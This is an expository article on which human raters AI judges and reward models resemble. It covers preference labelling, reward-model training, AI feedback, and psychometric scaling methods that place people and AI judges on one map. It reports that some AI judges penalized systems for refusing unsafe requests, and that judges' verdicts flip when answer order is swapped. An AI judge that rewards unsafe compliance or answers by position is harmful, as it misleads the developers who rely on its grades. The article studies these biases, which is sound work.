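# Which human raters AI judges resemble, and how a shared preference space can show it

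## Preference labels, AI judges and the question of whom they resemble

Developers train and grade chatbots largely on comparisons between answers. A rater reads a request with two candidate answers and records a preference label, which states which answer is better. At first the raters were people, but since 2022 developers have also used labels from AI judges. An AI judge is either a language model prompted to compare or rate texts, or a reward model, which gives each text a numerical score. People disagree about which answers are good, so any judge will agree with some people more than with others. Researchers try to find out which people AI judges resemble, using methods from psychological measurement and survey research.

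In one request from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four human labels each, a user asks what concepts the chatbot would put into a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One answer refuses, and the other calls the question fascinating and starts to answer it. A rater who sees a request about fiction will want the second answer, while a rater who worries about where such a conversation leads may well want the first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this pair in *Diverging Preferences* to illustrate disputes over refusals. They found that prompted AI judges consistently pick a winner even where people disagree, and that in an existing benchmark some of those verdicts penalized a system for refusing an unsafe request or for asking the user to clarify a vague one. An AI judge might well side with the raters who wanted an answer about the video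 game, but that wouldn't show who those raters are.

Splits like this are common. Zhang and colleagues counted a comparison as divergent when annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref are divergent, as are 24% in HelpSteer2, a second dataset of about 12,000 comparisons. Few of these disagreements are political. When the researchers sorted samples of them by cause, answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one case, the two answers about gold and silver necklaces were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in an answer played a part in 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. An AI judge may therefore turn out to resemble people who like long answers, a group that census categories don't identify.

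### How labels train a model

A common labelling form offers five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only its direction. When several people label the same pair, the standard practice is to take the majority vote and discard the minority's labels.

The usual tool for turning labels into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a rater preferring A depends only on the difference between the scores:

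P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the score as a latent utility, an unobserved quantity that the analyst infers from choices. In their running example, two chatbots are asked who the South African president is. One answers Jacob Zuma, and the other answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater prefers the second answer. That label shows only which answer should score higher. Estimating the size of the gap requires fitting many such pairs together.

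In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first train a reward model on the preference labels. They replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a component that produces one number, a score r, for a request and an answer. For each label, training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a penalty that shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from how it behaved before this training.

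The formula has no term for the rater. If 70 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting lead for A is the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 points. The lead is the same whether 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, or all 100 are nearly indifferent and each choose A seven times in ten. A majority vote discards more information, because it records the 70–30 split only as a win for A.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and tested them on 500 unseen comparisons from each. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner, and still 1.34 points apart when annotators had strong opposing preferences. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not solve the problem. A reward model that outputs a distribution of scores was better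 at distinguishing divisive pairs from agreed ones, improving AUROC by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reward models can therefore preserve some information about disagreement if they are not designed to give each answer a single score.

### How AI feedback entered training

AI feedback means labels or scores that an AI judge produces and a developer uses for training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced it at Anthropic for labelling harmlessness, while people continued to label helpfulness. An assistant model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A second model then read the conversation, a written principle and the two answers as multiple-choice options, and the researchers used the probabilities it gave the options as the label. They drew the principle at random for each comparison from 16 they had written. They trained the reward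 model on 182,831 comparisons labelled by AI and 135,296 labelled by people, so AI supplied about 57% of the labels. Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbots less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than chatbots trained with harm labels from people.

Under one of the principles, the labelling model had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." People differ about what such a person would say to someone planning a game about a coup, and the model chose based on what it had learned in training. Bai and colleagues described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo it.

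Unlike their experiment, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels on the same task, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Lee and colleagues trained one chatbot on human labels and another on AI labels, and asked people to compare each with a baseline trained on neither. For summaries, people preferred the AI-labelled version to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-labelled version 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. People rated 88% of the AI-labelled version's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled version. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. The ratings are averages over evaluators, so two chatbots with equal averages can still please different people.

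By 2026, AI feedback was a default method in the later stages of training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Lambert says it plays an even larger part in evaluation, where human labels would often be too expensive or too slow. He estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label less than a cent. From late 2024 through 2025, developers also began to use AI judges with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular request, to provide rewards on tasks without a checkable answer. Lambert writes as a practitioner and gives no figures for how widely AI feedback is used. He adds that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, and that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

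His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. When ten people label the same pair, their quirks partly cancel, whereas a single AI judge labeling a million pairs applies the same leaning to all of them. Prompts offer limited protection against this bias. A well-known one, written for the chatbot test MT-Bench, includes instructions to be impartial, ignore length and be as objective as possible. These instructions suit questions with a right answer, but the refusal in the video game case is not objectively better or worse than the reply.

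### What an overall agreement rate leaves out

Researchers usually check an AI judge by counting how often its labels match human labels. Lee and colleagues call their version of this measure "AI Labeler Alignment". They convert each AI label to a single choice, score it 1 if it matches the human choice and 0 if it doesn't, and average the scores over the dataset. The average helps identify bad judges, but it can't show which human raters a good judge resembles.

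Suppose a younger and an older rater each label the same 100 comparisons. They agree on 60 and disagree on 40. AI judges J and K both match the shared label on 50 of the 60. On the other 40, J always matches the younger rater and K always matches the older one.

| AI judge | Agreement with the younger rater | Agreement with the older rater | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 90% | 50% | 70% |
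| K | 50% | 90% | 70% |

J and K give opposite answers on every contested comparison and get the same score. A third judge that answered the 40 contested comparisons by coin toss would also score about 70%. When two raters disagree, a judge matches exactly one of their labels whatever it answers, so its answers on the contested comparisons cannot change its score.

The total does change if one group outnumbers the other. With three younger raters for every older one and the same pattern of answers, J would score 80% and K 60%. K would look like the worse judge only because it agreed more with the smaller group.

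The choice of comparisons also matters. For their summarisation data, Lee and colleagues computed agreement only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. This is reasonable for tuning a labelling prompt, but it probably removes many of the pairs that would have distinguished J from K.

Reporting agreement separately for each subgroup of raters who share a recorded trait, such as age or politics, solves part of this problem. But members of a subgroup disagree with one another, and the trait that matters may be one that nobody recorded, such as a preference for short answers. A more general approach gives every rater a position on a kind of map, called a latent space, where two people are close together if they tend to judge the same answers alike. The map's directions are estimated from the ratings, and one might separate raters who tolerate risky requests from those who don't.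 Factor models and Rasch models are two ways to estimate such a map. An AI judge that has rated the same answers can have a position on it too.

We can then ask precisely which people AI judges are close to on the map, and whether replacing human labels with AI labels narrows the range of views in the labels. If the AI judges were all in one small region, they would cover less of the map than a varied group of people, even if each had a respectable agreement rate. How much of the range would be lost depends on how varied the human raters were.

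### Who the human raters have been

The human raters were few, and developers did not choose them to represent any wider group. The best-documented case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced it, reports a team of about 40 contractors. OpenAI selected them partly on how well they spotted sensitive requests and partly on how often their labels agreed with those of its own researchers, which favours people who already judge as the researchers do. The paper describes the group as "clearly not representative" of the people who will use the models or be affected by them.

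According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document such choices, about 75% of the contractors were under 35 and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), an article on whose culture and values the method carries, gives the largest ethnic groups as Southeast Asian, at 52.6%, and White, at 31.6%. (*Decoding Alignment* treats the first figure as a location.)

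Other OpenAI projects of the period drew on different but no broader groups of raters. In a voluntary survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the 21 labellers who responded were more likely to be White and American. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions by browsing the web, 56 contractors supplied the data. The five most active provided around half of it, so their tastes could weigh heavily in a reward model trained on it.

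A label can reflect the rater's instructions as well as the rater's own view. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, an instruction that earlier workers had not received. They measured a much smaller gap in harmlessness between two kinds of chatbot than in their previous study, and suspected that the new instruction was the cause. An AI judge that matches such labels may be matching the instructions as much as the raters who followed them.

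The pool may have widened since. The 2024 article on culture and values argues that feedback became much more diverse once ChatGPT's users, who were in 193 countries by January 2024, could rate its answers. But the option to rate answers doesn't show whose ratings were used to train a reward model, and *Decoding Alignment* found no published information about the annotators for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later models.

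## Statistical models that place people and AI judges in one space

To say that an AI judge is close to one group of people and far from another, a researcher needs to place the judge and both groups on a common scale. Correlation isn't enough, because a judge that scores every answer two points below a group's average correlates perfectly with the group but disagrees with it about every score. Political scientists met this problem when they compared legislators with voters. Miller and Stokes correlated the two sets of positions in 1963, and Achen later objected that even a very high correlation doesn't show that legislators take positions near those of their constituents. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, describe the remedy that later researchers adopted, joint scaling, which estimates the positions of both groups in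 one model from answers to the same questions. The same approach works for people and AI judges, and the available models differ mainly in how many numbers they use to describe each rater.

### The many-facet Rasch model

In the simplest Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, the log odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. (Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities.) The many-facet version adds a term for the rater. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to hate speech. Their raters, human and AI, answer ten questions about each social media comment, such as whether it is insulting or supports violence, usually on a five-option scale. The model describes the choice between one option, k, and the option just below it:

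log [P(option k) / P(option k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is the score of comment n, which is higher for more hateful comments. The difficulty δ_i is higher for questions that only extreme comments satisfy, so a question about genocide should have a higher value than one about disrespect. The severity α_j is how much evidence rater j needs before giving a higher rating. A severe rater therefore calls fewer comments hateful, although the word may suggest the opposite. The threshold τ_k is how hard it is to move up to option k from the one below.

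Suppose a question has three options (disagree, neutral and agree) with thresholds at −1 and +1, and a comment's score exceeds the question's difficulty by one point. A rater with severity 0 chooses "agree" 47% of the time, "neutral" 47% and "disagree" 6%. For a rater with severity 1, the figures are 21%, 58% and 21%.

In this model, raters differ only in severity. Severity lowers the log odds by the same amount for every comment and every question, so the model can't represent a rater who is strict about insults to one group and lenient about insults to another, though such people obviously exist. Researchers in the Rasch tradition keep the model simple anyway and treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the property they are trying to measure. The benefit is that, if the model fits, comparisons between comments on its scale don't depend on who rated them.

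Estimating a rater's severity requires ratings of single texts, because a rater who marks everything down by two points doesn't change the gap between two answers. For pairs, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) instead models the log odds that judge j prefers candidate A in pair i as a_j q_i + b_j, plus noise. The term q_i is the preference shared by the whole panel of judges, a_j is how strongly judge j responds to it, and b_j is that judge's own lean toward candidate A. Since a_j must be positive, judges can differ in how firmly they follow the panel, but none can systematically prefer what the panel rejects. The model therefore can't fit the imaginary judges J and K of the previous section, who gave opposite answers on every contested comparison, without at least one more number for each judge.

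### Ideal-point and factor models

Political scientists developed ideal-point models to place legislators on a line by their votes. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, set out the standard derivation, in which each legislator has a preferred policy and votes for whichever outcome is closer to it, with some random error. The same reasoning works for a rater at position θ who chooses between answer A at position ζ and answer B at position ψ. The rater's utility from an answer is minus the squared distance to it, plus error. Subtracting one utility from the other gives

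U(A) − U(B) = −(θ − ζ)² + (θ − ψ)² + error = (ψ² − ζ²) + 2(ζ − ψ)θ + error

The square of θ cancels, which leaves a straight line in the rater's position. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(α + βθ), with α = (ψ² − ζ²)/σ and β = 2(ζ − ψ)/σ

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Put a refusal (B) at 0 and a full reply (A) at 1, and set σ to 1. A rater at 0.8 then prefers the full reply 73% of the time and a rater at 0.2 does so 27% of the time. A rater at 0.5, midway between the answers, is indifferent.

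The number β is the item's discrimination, which measures how much a choice on that item depends on the rater's position. When both answers sit at the same point, β is zero and we learn nothing about the rater from the choice. Lewis and Tausanovitch give the example of a survey question about ice cream flavours, from which a researcher would learn nothing about anyone's politics.

A factor model extends this to several dimensions. The product βθ becomes a weighted sum, β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + …, where each θ is the rater's position on one axis and each β is the item's weight on that axis. If the first axis is tolerance of risky requests and the second is a liking for long answers, a comparison between a long reply and a short refusal might have weights of 1 and 0.5. A tolerant rater who dislikes length, at (1, −1), gets a sum of 0.5 and leans toward the reply. A cautious rater who likes length, at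 (−1, 1), gets −0.5 and leans toward the refusal. The analyst can't tell the two motives apart from a single choice, so they need many comparisons that mix them in different proportions.

A model with too few axes places raters who choose the same answer for different reasons near one another. Seo and colleagues describe a well-known case from the US House of Representatives, where a group of progressive Democrats known as the Squad sometimes voted against their own party's bills because the bills didn't go far enough. Republicans voted against the same bills for the opposite reason, so a standard one-dimensional method ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of House Democrats. Seo and colleagues add a correction term for each individual vote and penalise the model for every correction that isn't zero, so only votes that clash badly with a legislator's overall record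 receive one. This moves Ocasio-Cortez back to the progressive wing. Similarly, if an AI judge rejects risky answers because they are badly formatted, a model with only a caution axis will put it among the cautious people.

### Models based on distance

Jeon, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping Unobserved Item-Respondent Interactions*, keep the simple Rasch model and add a map to it. In their latent space item response model, every respondent j has a point a_j and every item i has a point b_i in the same space, usually a plane:

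log odds of a positive response = α_j + β_i − γ · d(a_j, b_i)

In this equation, α_j is the respondent's general tendency to respond positively, and β_i is how readily people in general respond positively to that item. The last term subtracts the distance between the two points, multiplied by a weight γ. When γ is zero, the map has no effect and the equation reduces to the Rasch model.

Their example is a test with three algebra and three geometry questions, all equally hard. Two students get only the algebra right, and two get only the geometry right. All four have three correct answers, so the Rasch model gives them the same ability estimate. In a simulation of the same pattern with 100 students, the map put the algebra students at the bottom left and the geometry students at the top right, each group near the questions it could answer. Jeon and colleagues then had 20 of the 100 answer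 at random, and those 20 landed in the middle. An AI judge at the centre of a map may therefore have moderate preferences or be inconsistent. Running the judge several times on the same items would help distinguish the two.

Distance is also easier to read off a plot than the weighted sum of a factor model. That sum depends on the angle between a rater's position and an item's weights and is zero whenever they are at right angles. Jeon and colleagues compare the points (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0), which almost touch, with (0, 100) and (100, 0), which are 141 units apart. The sum is zero for both pairs, so anyone who reads a factor plot only by how close the points are will misread it.

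They also fitted the model to answers from 642 people who said whether abortion should be legal in each of seven situations. Between 42% and 53% said yes to four of them, such as a couple who could not afford more children. At least 86% said yes to the other three: a likely defect in the baby, serious danger to the woman's health, and rape. The map separated these two groups of situations. It placed a few people near the first group because they said yes to most of those situations and no to most of the others, but it does not explain why they answered in this unusual way. People's overall tendencies to say yes had a rank correlation of 0.95 with those from the Rasch model, so the map added information while the ranking of people by that tendency changed little.

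Directions on a map can reflect answering habits as well as views. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, fitted the distance model to 1,348 language models that had answered 5,761 benchmark questions. On one task, about navigation, the questions formed two clusters on the map, one with the 145 questions whose correct answer was "No" and the other with the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Some language models seem to have done better on one kind than the other, whatever the question was about.

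AI judges similarly tend to prefer whichever answer comes first. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three judges compare the same pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the judges' preferences on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items. Researchers who show each pair in only one order could mistake this effect for a difference in taste.

### What the ratings leave undetermined

Many sets of positions fit the same ratings equally well. Like the Bradley-Terry model, the many-facet Rasch model has no natural zero, because an analyst can add one point to every comment's score and every rater's severity without changing any prediction. Models with a discrimination parameter also have no natural unit. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that the model's predictions stay the same if an analyst multiplies every position and threshold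 by a positive number, adds the same constant to each, and divides every discrimination by that positive number.

The sign of an axis is arbitrary as well. Reversing every rater's position and every item's weight on it doesn't change their products, so the ratings don't determine whether cautious people get positive or negative numbers. With two or more axes, the analyst can also rotate the whole map. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise readers to interpret the relative distances between points rather than their coordinates, and Luo and colleagues leave the axes off their maps for the same reason. A claim that the horizontal axis represents politics needs other evidence, such as the content of the items at either end or the recorded politics of the raters.

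In a factor model, the ratings don't determine even the relative distances between raters. If a judge is at (0, 0), group P at (1, 0) and group Q at (0, 1.2), P is nearer to the judge. Doubling every rater's position on the first axis and halving every item's weight there leaves all the predictions unchanged, but P is now 2 units from the judge and Q is still 1.2 away, so Q is nearer. Analysts choose the scale by convention. Lewis and Tausanovitch, for instance, scale the positions to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the scaling includes both people and AI judges, adding more judges changes the unit used for distances between people. It is better to fix the unit from the human ratings and to check whether the nearest group stays the same under other reasonable choices.

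### Shared items and known raters

A statistical method alone cannot put people and AI judges on a common scale if the two groups rate different sets of answers. Lewis and Tausanovitch show that the analyst could shift or stretch all the judges' positions, adjust the parameters of the judges' items to compensate, and fit the human ratings exactly as well as before. A common scale requires either raters who belong to both groups or items that both groups have rated. Since no AI judge is also a person, the groups must share items.

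For an item to count as shared, a person and an AI judge at the same position must have the same probability of each response, so the item must have the same difficulty and discrimination for both groups. Identical wording doesn't guarantee this. If this holds, one item is enough to convert between the two groups' scales. Suppose a model fitted only to the human ratings gives an item a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1, so that the probability of a yes is Φ(2x − 1), where x is a position on the human scale. A separate fit to the judges' ratings gives the same item a probability of Φ(x*), where x* is a position on the judges' scale. The two probabilities are equal if x = 0.5 + 0.5x*, and this formula converts every judge's position to the human scale.

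With only one shared item, the analyst can always find a formula like this, even if people and judges understand the item quite differently. A second shared item allows a check, because the same conversion has to work for it too. If its human version is Φ(x), its version for the judges should be Φ(0.5x* + 0.5). A clear departure would show that at least one of the items works differently for people and judges.

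Researchers can easily get items rated by both people and AI judges, since they can run a judge on anything a person has rated. Items rated by more than one person are scarcer. Jha looked for them in four datasets. In PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people rate the same item. AI judges could rate all the conversations, but then their ratings would be the only link between one person's ratings and another's, and would largely determine the directions of the human map.

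Several people rated each answer in HelpSteer2, but the data don't identify them. Zhang and colleagues could still count how often the annotators disagreed. However, a map requires knowing whether the person who preferred the short answer on one item also preferred the short one on the next.

MultiPref is more suitable because two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison, and the dataset keeps their individual labels. Community Alignment, another preference dataset, also has several people rate the same items. No one has to rate every item. If Ana and Ben rate some of the same items, and Ben and Chloe share others, the model can compare Ana with Chloe through Ben. Error accumulates over long chains of shared items, but having many people rate a few of the same items makes the scale more stable. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and Boudol use, has 50,070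 comments labelled by 11,143 human annotators, and 70 of the comments have more than 200 annotations each.

### The nearest group can still be far away

Even with good data, a map built from human ratings can only show directions along which people differ. For example, in a space with three axes, group P might average (2, 1, 0) and group Q (2, −1, 0), with an AI judge at (2, 0.2, 1.5). Individuals vary along the first two axes, but all are at zero on the third, which might represent a preference for bullet points that the judge has and no person in the sample does.

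A map of the people alone is a plane made up of the first two axes. On it the judge is 0.8 from P and 1.2 from Q, which looks like a fairly close match with P, since the groups themselves are 2 apart. In the full space the distances are

to P: √(0.8² + 1.5²) = 1.70

to Q: √(1.2² + 1.5²) = 1.92

P is still the nearest group because the third axis adds the same 1.5² to both squared distances. But the judge is now almost as far from P as P is from Q. So although the judge resembles P more than Q, it would be misleading to say that it represents P.

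The third axis appears only if the items differ along it. If none of the answers contained bullet points, the judge's preference would have no effect on its ratings, and no model could recover it. The choice of items therefore limits how different a judge can look, just as the choice of people does.

### Anchoring compared with a free joint fit

An analyst can build a shared space by fitting the model to human and AI ratings together, so that both determine the axes. The alternative is anchoring, in which the analyst estimates the axes from human ratings alone and then holds them fixed while placing the AI judges.

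Suppose four people disagree on one axis, with two at +1 and two at −1, and are all at 0 on a second axis. We add k identical AI judges, each at 0 on the disputed axis and 1.5 on the second. A method such as principal component analysis chooses its first axis to be the direction in which the raters are most spread out, measured by the sum of squared distances from the mean. On the disputed axis that sum is always 4, because the judges are at the mean. On the second axis it is 9k/(k + 4), which grows with each judge added.

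| Number of identical judges (k) | Spread on the disputed axis | Spread on the human–machine axis | What the first axis shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.80 | The human dispute |
| 2 | 4 | 3.00 | The human dispute |
| 3 | 4 | 3.86 | The human dispute |
| 4 | 4 | 4.50 | People against machines |
| 9 | 4 | 6.23 | People against machines |

With four or more copies of the same AI judge, the first axis separates people from machines, and all four people have the same position on it. This happens even though the extra copies add no new opinion. The disagreement among the people moves to the second axis, so an analyst who keeps only the first will miss it and may conclude that people agree with one another. The same can happen in studies that include several versions of one language model, or different models that judge alike.

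Anchoring avoids this problem but introduces another. The four people differ only on the disputed axis, so the anchored scale has only that axis. Each judge lands at 0, one unit from every person and midway between the two camps, and so looks neutral. Its real distance from each person is √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.80, but the part on the second axis appears only as ratings that the model fails to predict. A careful analyst would report the size of that misfit next to the position. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) examines the related question of whether the items that remain hard to judge after the model is fitted are the same for people and AI judges.

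Sachdeva and Boudol fit the many-facet Rasch model in three ways. The human-only fit estimates every term from the human ratings. The human-anchored fit keeps the comment scores and question difficulties from the first fit and estimates only the severities and thresholds of the AI raters. The LLM-only fit discards the human ratings and estimates every term from the AI ratings, as happens when a developer uses AI judges without any human reference. Comparing the first and third fits shows whether AI ratings produce the same scale as human ratings.

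Scales built from AI ratings also call for caution because AI judges that are too alike would probably distort a map of preferences. A similar problem occurs in educational testing, where some researchers use language models to simulate students, hoping to estimate how hard questions are without testing real students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that when the simulated students are too alike, the estimated difficulties become unreliable, especially for easy questions that nearly all of them get right. The estimates also span a narrower range than those from real students.

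Political scientists have had the same trouble with free joint fits. Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, found that the standard way of scaling citizens and politicians together can suffer from "potentially problematic pathologies", and offered a technique for restricting which dimension the model estimates. Anchoring seems the better default for studying whom AI judges resemble, because the aim is to compare human groups, and the human map should not depend on how many judges a researcher runs. A free joint fit is still useful as a check, preferably with near-identical judges counted once and enough axes to show both the human dispute and the gap between people and machines. An anchored scale is limited to the range of people used to build it, so one anchored to the InstructGPT contractors would only show where judges stand among those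 contractors.

### Whether a question works the same way for people and machines

All of these methods assume that at least some items mean the same thing to people and AI judges. Psychometricians call a failure of this assumption differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) says it occurs in exams when students of equal ability in different groups have systematically different chances of answering a question correctly. When it is uniform, the question is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability. If the question's discrimination differs between the groups, the amount varies with ability.

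In the Rasch setting, the test consists of adding a term. Sachdeva and Boudol extend the anchored model with μ_ij, an extra severity that rater j applies only to question i:

log [P(option k) / P(option k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − μ_ij

If μ_ij is near zero, the question works for that AI rater as it does for people, after adjusting for the rater's general severity. A value of 0.5 means that the odds of moving up one option are about 0.61 times what the rater's other answers predict. Ten questions and nine AI raters give 90 such terms to test. A similar term for the group that a comment targets can show whether a judge applies a different standard to, for example, insults against Muslims than to insults against women. Psychometricians call this second use differential rater functioning.

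Lewis and Tausanovitch use a broader test. They fit one model in which the shared items have the same parameters for both groups and another in which the groups have nothing in common. If the items work alike, the first model should fit almost as well as the second. They applied the test to data from two influential studies that had placed American voters and politicians on one scale. In one, the survey described 27 Senate votes, such as one on requiring guns to be sold with child safety locks, and asked people how they would have voted. The other covered 8,219 survey respondents and 629 elected officials, with 17 linking questions. Both datasets failed the test, and the loss of fit was larger than the loss from moving the two groups a long way apart on the scale. An analyst who accepts the shared items would therefore have to accept a very wide range of answers about how far apart voters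 and politicians are.

Their paper is a preliminary draft and isn't about AI, but the explanation they offer could also apply to AI judges. Survey respondents make quick judgements with little information, while senators have briefings from staff and may vote for a bill as a signal or because of something else in it. People and AI judges also rate under different conditions. A crowdworker may skim two long answers in a minute and check none of the facts, whereas a language model processes the full text and may have instructions that the crowdworker never saw.

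These tests cannot detect a difference that makes every question harder for AI judges by the same amount, because the model attributes it to severity. Differential functioning is always measured relative to the other questions, so the analyst has to assume that some of them work properly. The estimates can also be implausibly large. In the exam study, the researchers divided students at the median ability and estimated a shift of 76.61 log odds for one question, which is larger than any real difference in difficulty. Such a figure usually means that almost everyone in one group gave the same response, so the data place no limit on the estimate. This could easily happen with AI judges that nearly always agree.

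Raters can also use the same scale differently. Two people may hold the same view of an answer but give it a 3 and a 5, because one of them saves the top scores for exceptional work. *Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* corrects for such differences when estimating positions from political surveys, in which respondents understand a liberal–conservative scale differently and so distort where they place both the parties and themselves. An AI judge that seldom uses the lower half of a scale needs a similar correction before its scores can be compared with human ones.

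Tests for differential functioning require the analyst to name the groups in advance. A test that uses the natural grouping, people and machines, could miss a more important division within either group. The distance model of Jeon and colleagues doesn't need predefined groups. It places raters who respond unusually to the same items near one another, and the analyst can then look for what they have in common.

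### Why a group's average position can mislead

Researchers often summarise a subgroup by its mean position and measure how far a judge is from it, which can mislead when the subgroup is split. Suppose half of group R is at (0, 2) and the other half is at (0, −2), while everyone in group S is at (1, 0). A judge at (0.3, 0) is 0.3 from R's mean, which is (0, 0), and 0.7 from S's, so R looks like the better match even though the judge is about 2.02 from every member of R and only 0.7 from every member of S.

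The arithmetic behind this is general:

average squared distance to the members = squared distance to the mean + the group's own spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the members from their mean. For R the right-hand side is 0.09 + 4, and for S it is 0.49 + 0. A comparison of means uses only the first term. It will favour whichever group has its centre near the judge, including groups whose members agree on little and whose centre is a place where none of them stands.

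Jha found that the two experts who labelled the same comparison in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref assumes that annotators don't vary within either of its two pools, crowdworkers and experts. Because only two people from each pool labelled each comparison, a tie-breaking rule has to supply the "expert view" on about half of the dataset. Jha tried several rules on the same labels, and the share of comparisons on which experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

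## AI raters on scales calibrated by people

When enough people have rated the same texts, anchoring lets researchers compare an AI rater with individual people on one scale. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for hate speech and found that all nine language models they tested had lower severity in the Rasch model than the median human rater, meaning that the models call comments hateful more readily. This doesn't show which people the models resemble, since half of the human raters are also below the median.

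### The people who set the scale

The human ratings come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker received $7 for rating 26 comments, which took a median of 49 minutes. Workers answered ten questions about each comment. Nine cover its sentiment, how respectful it is, whether it insults, humiliates, dehumanises or attacks a group, whether it treats the group as inferior, and whether it calls for violence or mass killing. The tenth asks directly whether the comment is hate speech.

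Six of each worker's 26 comments came from a shared reference set of 70. In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) report choosing ten of these comments to exemplify each of seven levels, from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the models' severities from the 70 comments, so the estimates are based largely on clear examples. Borderline comments, on which people probably differ more, might give different results.

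The human raters in the corpus differ a good deal in severity. Kennedy and colleagues report a rater separation reliability of 94%, meaning that about 94% of the variation in estimated severity reflects real differences between raters and the rest is estimation error. They don't treat the resulting disagreement as a fault, because two raters with very different severities should rate the same comment differently. The model only requires each rater to apply a consistent threshold.

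Quality checks reduced the pool from 11,143 raters to 8,472. Most of the criteria targeted careless work, such as finishing too quickly, but one removed raters with extreme severities. If the raters closest to a model were among those removed, the model would look more unusual than it is. Sachdeva and Boudol write that they calibrated their scale on the full corpus, but it is unclear whether that included the removed raters.

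### Nine models below the median person

Sachdeva and Boudol gave each model the ten questions in their original wording and anchored the fit to the human ratings. The table lists the severities they estimated. The third column shows how each model's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring options compare with those of a rater whose severity is zero. The last column gives the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability, as of May 2026.

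| Model | Severity | Odds of the more hateful option, relative to a rater at zero | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.2 times | 47.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.3 times | 57.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.5 times | 41.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.5 times | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.6 times | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.7 times | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.0 times | 38.6 |
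| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.1 times | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.6 times | 14.5 |

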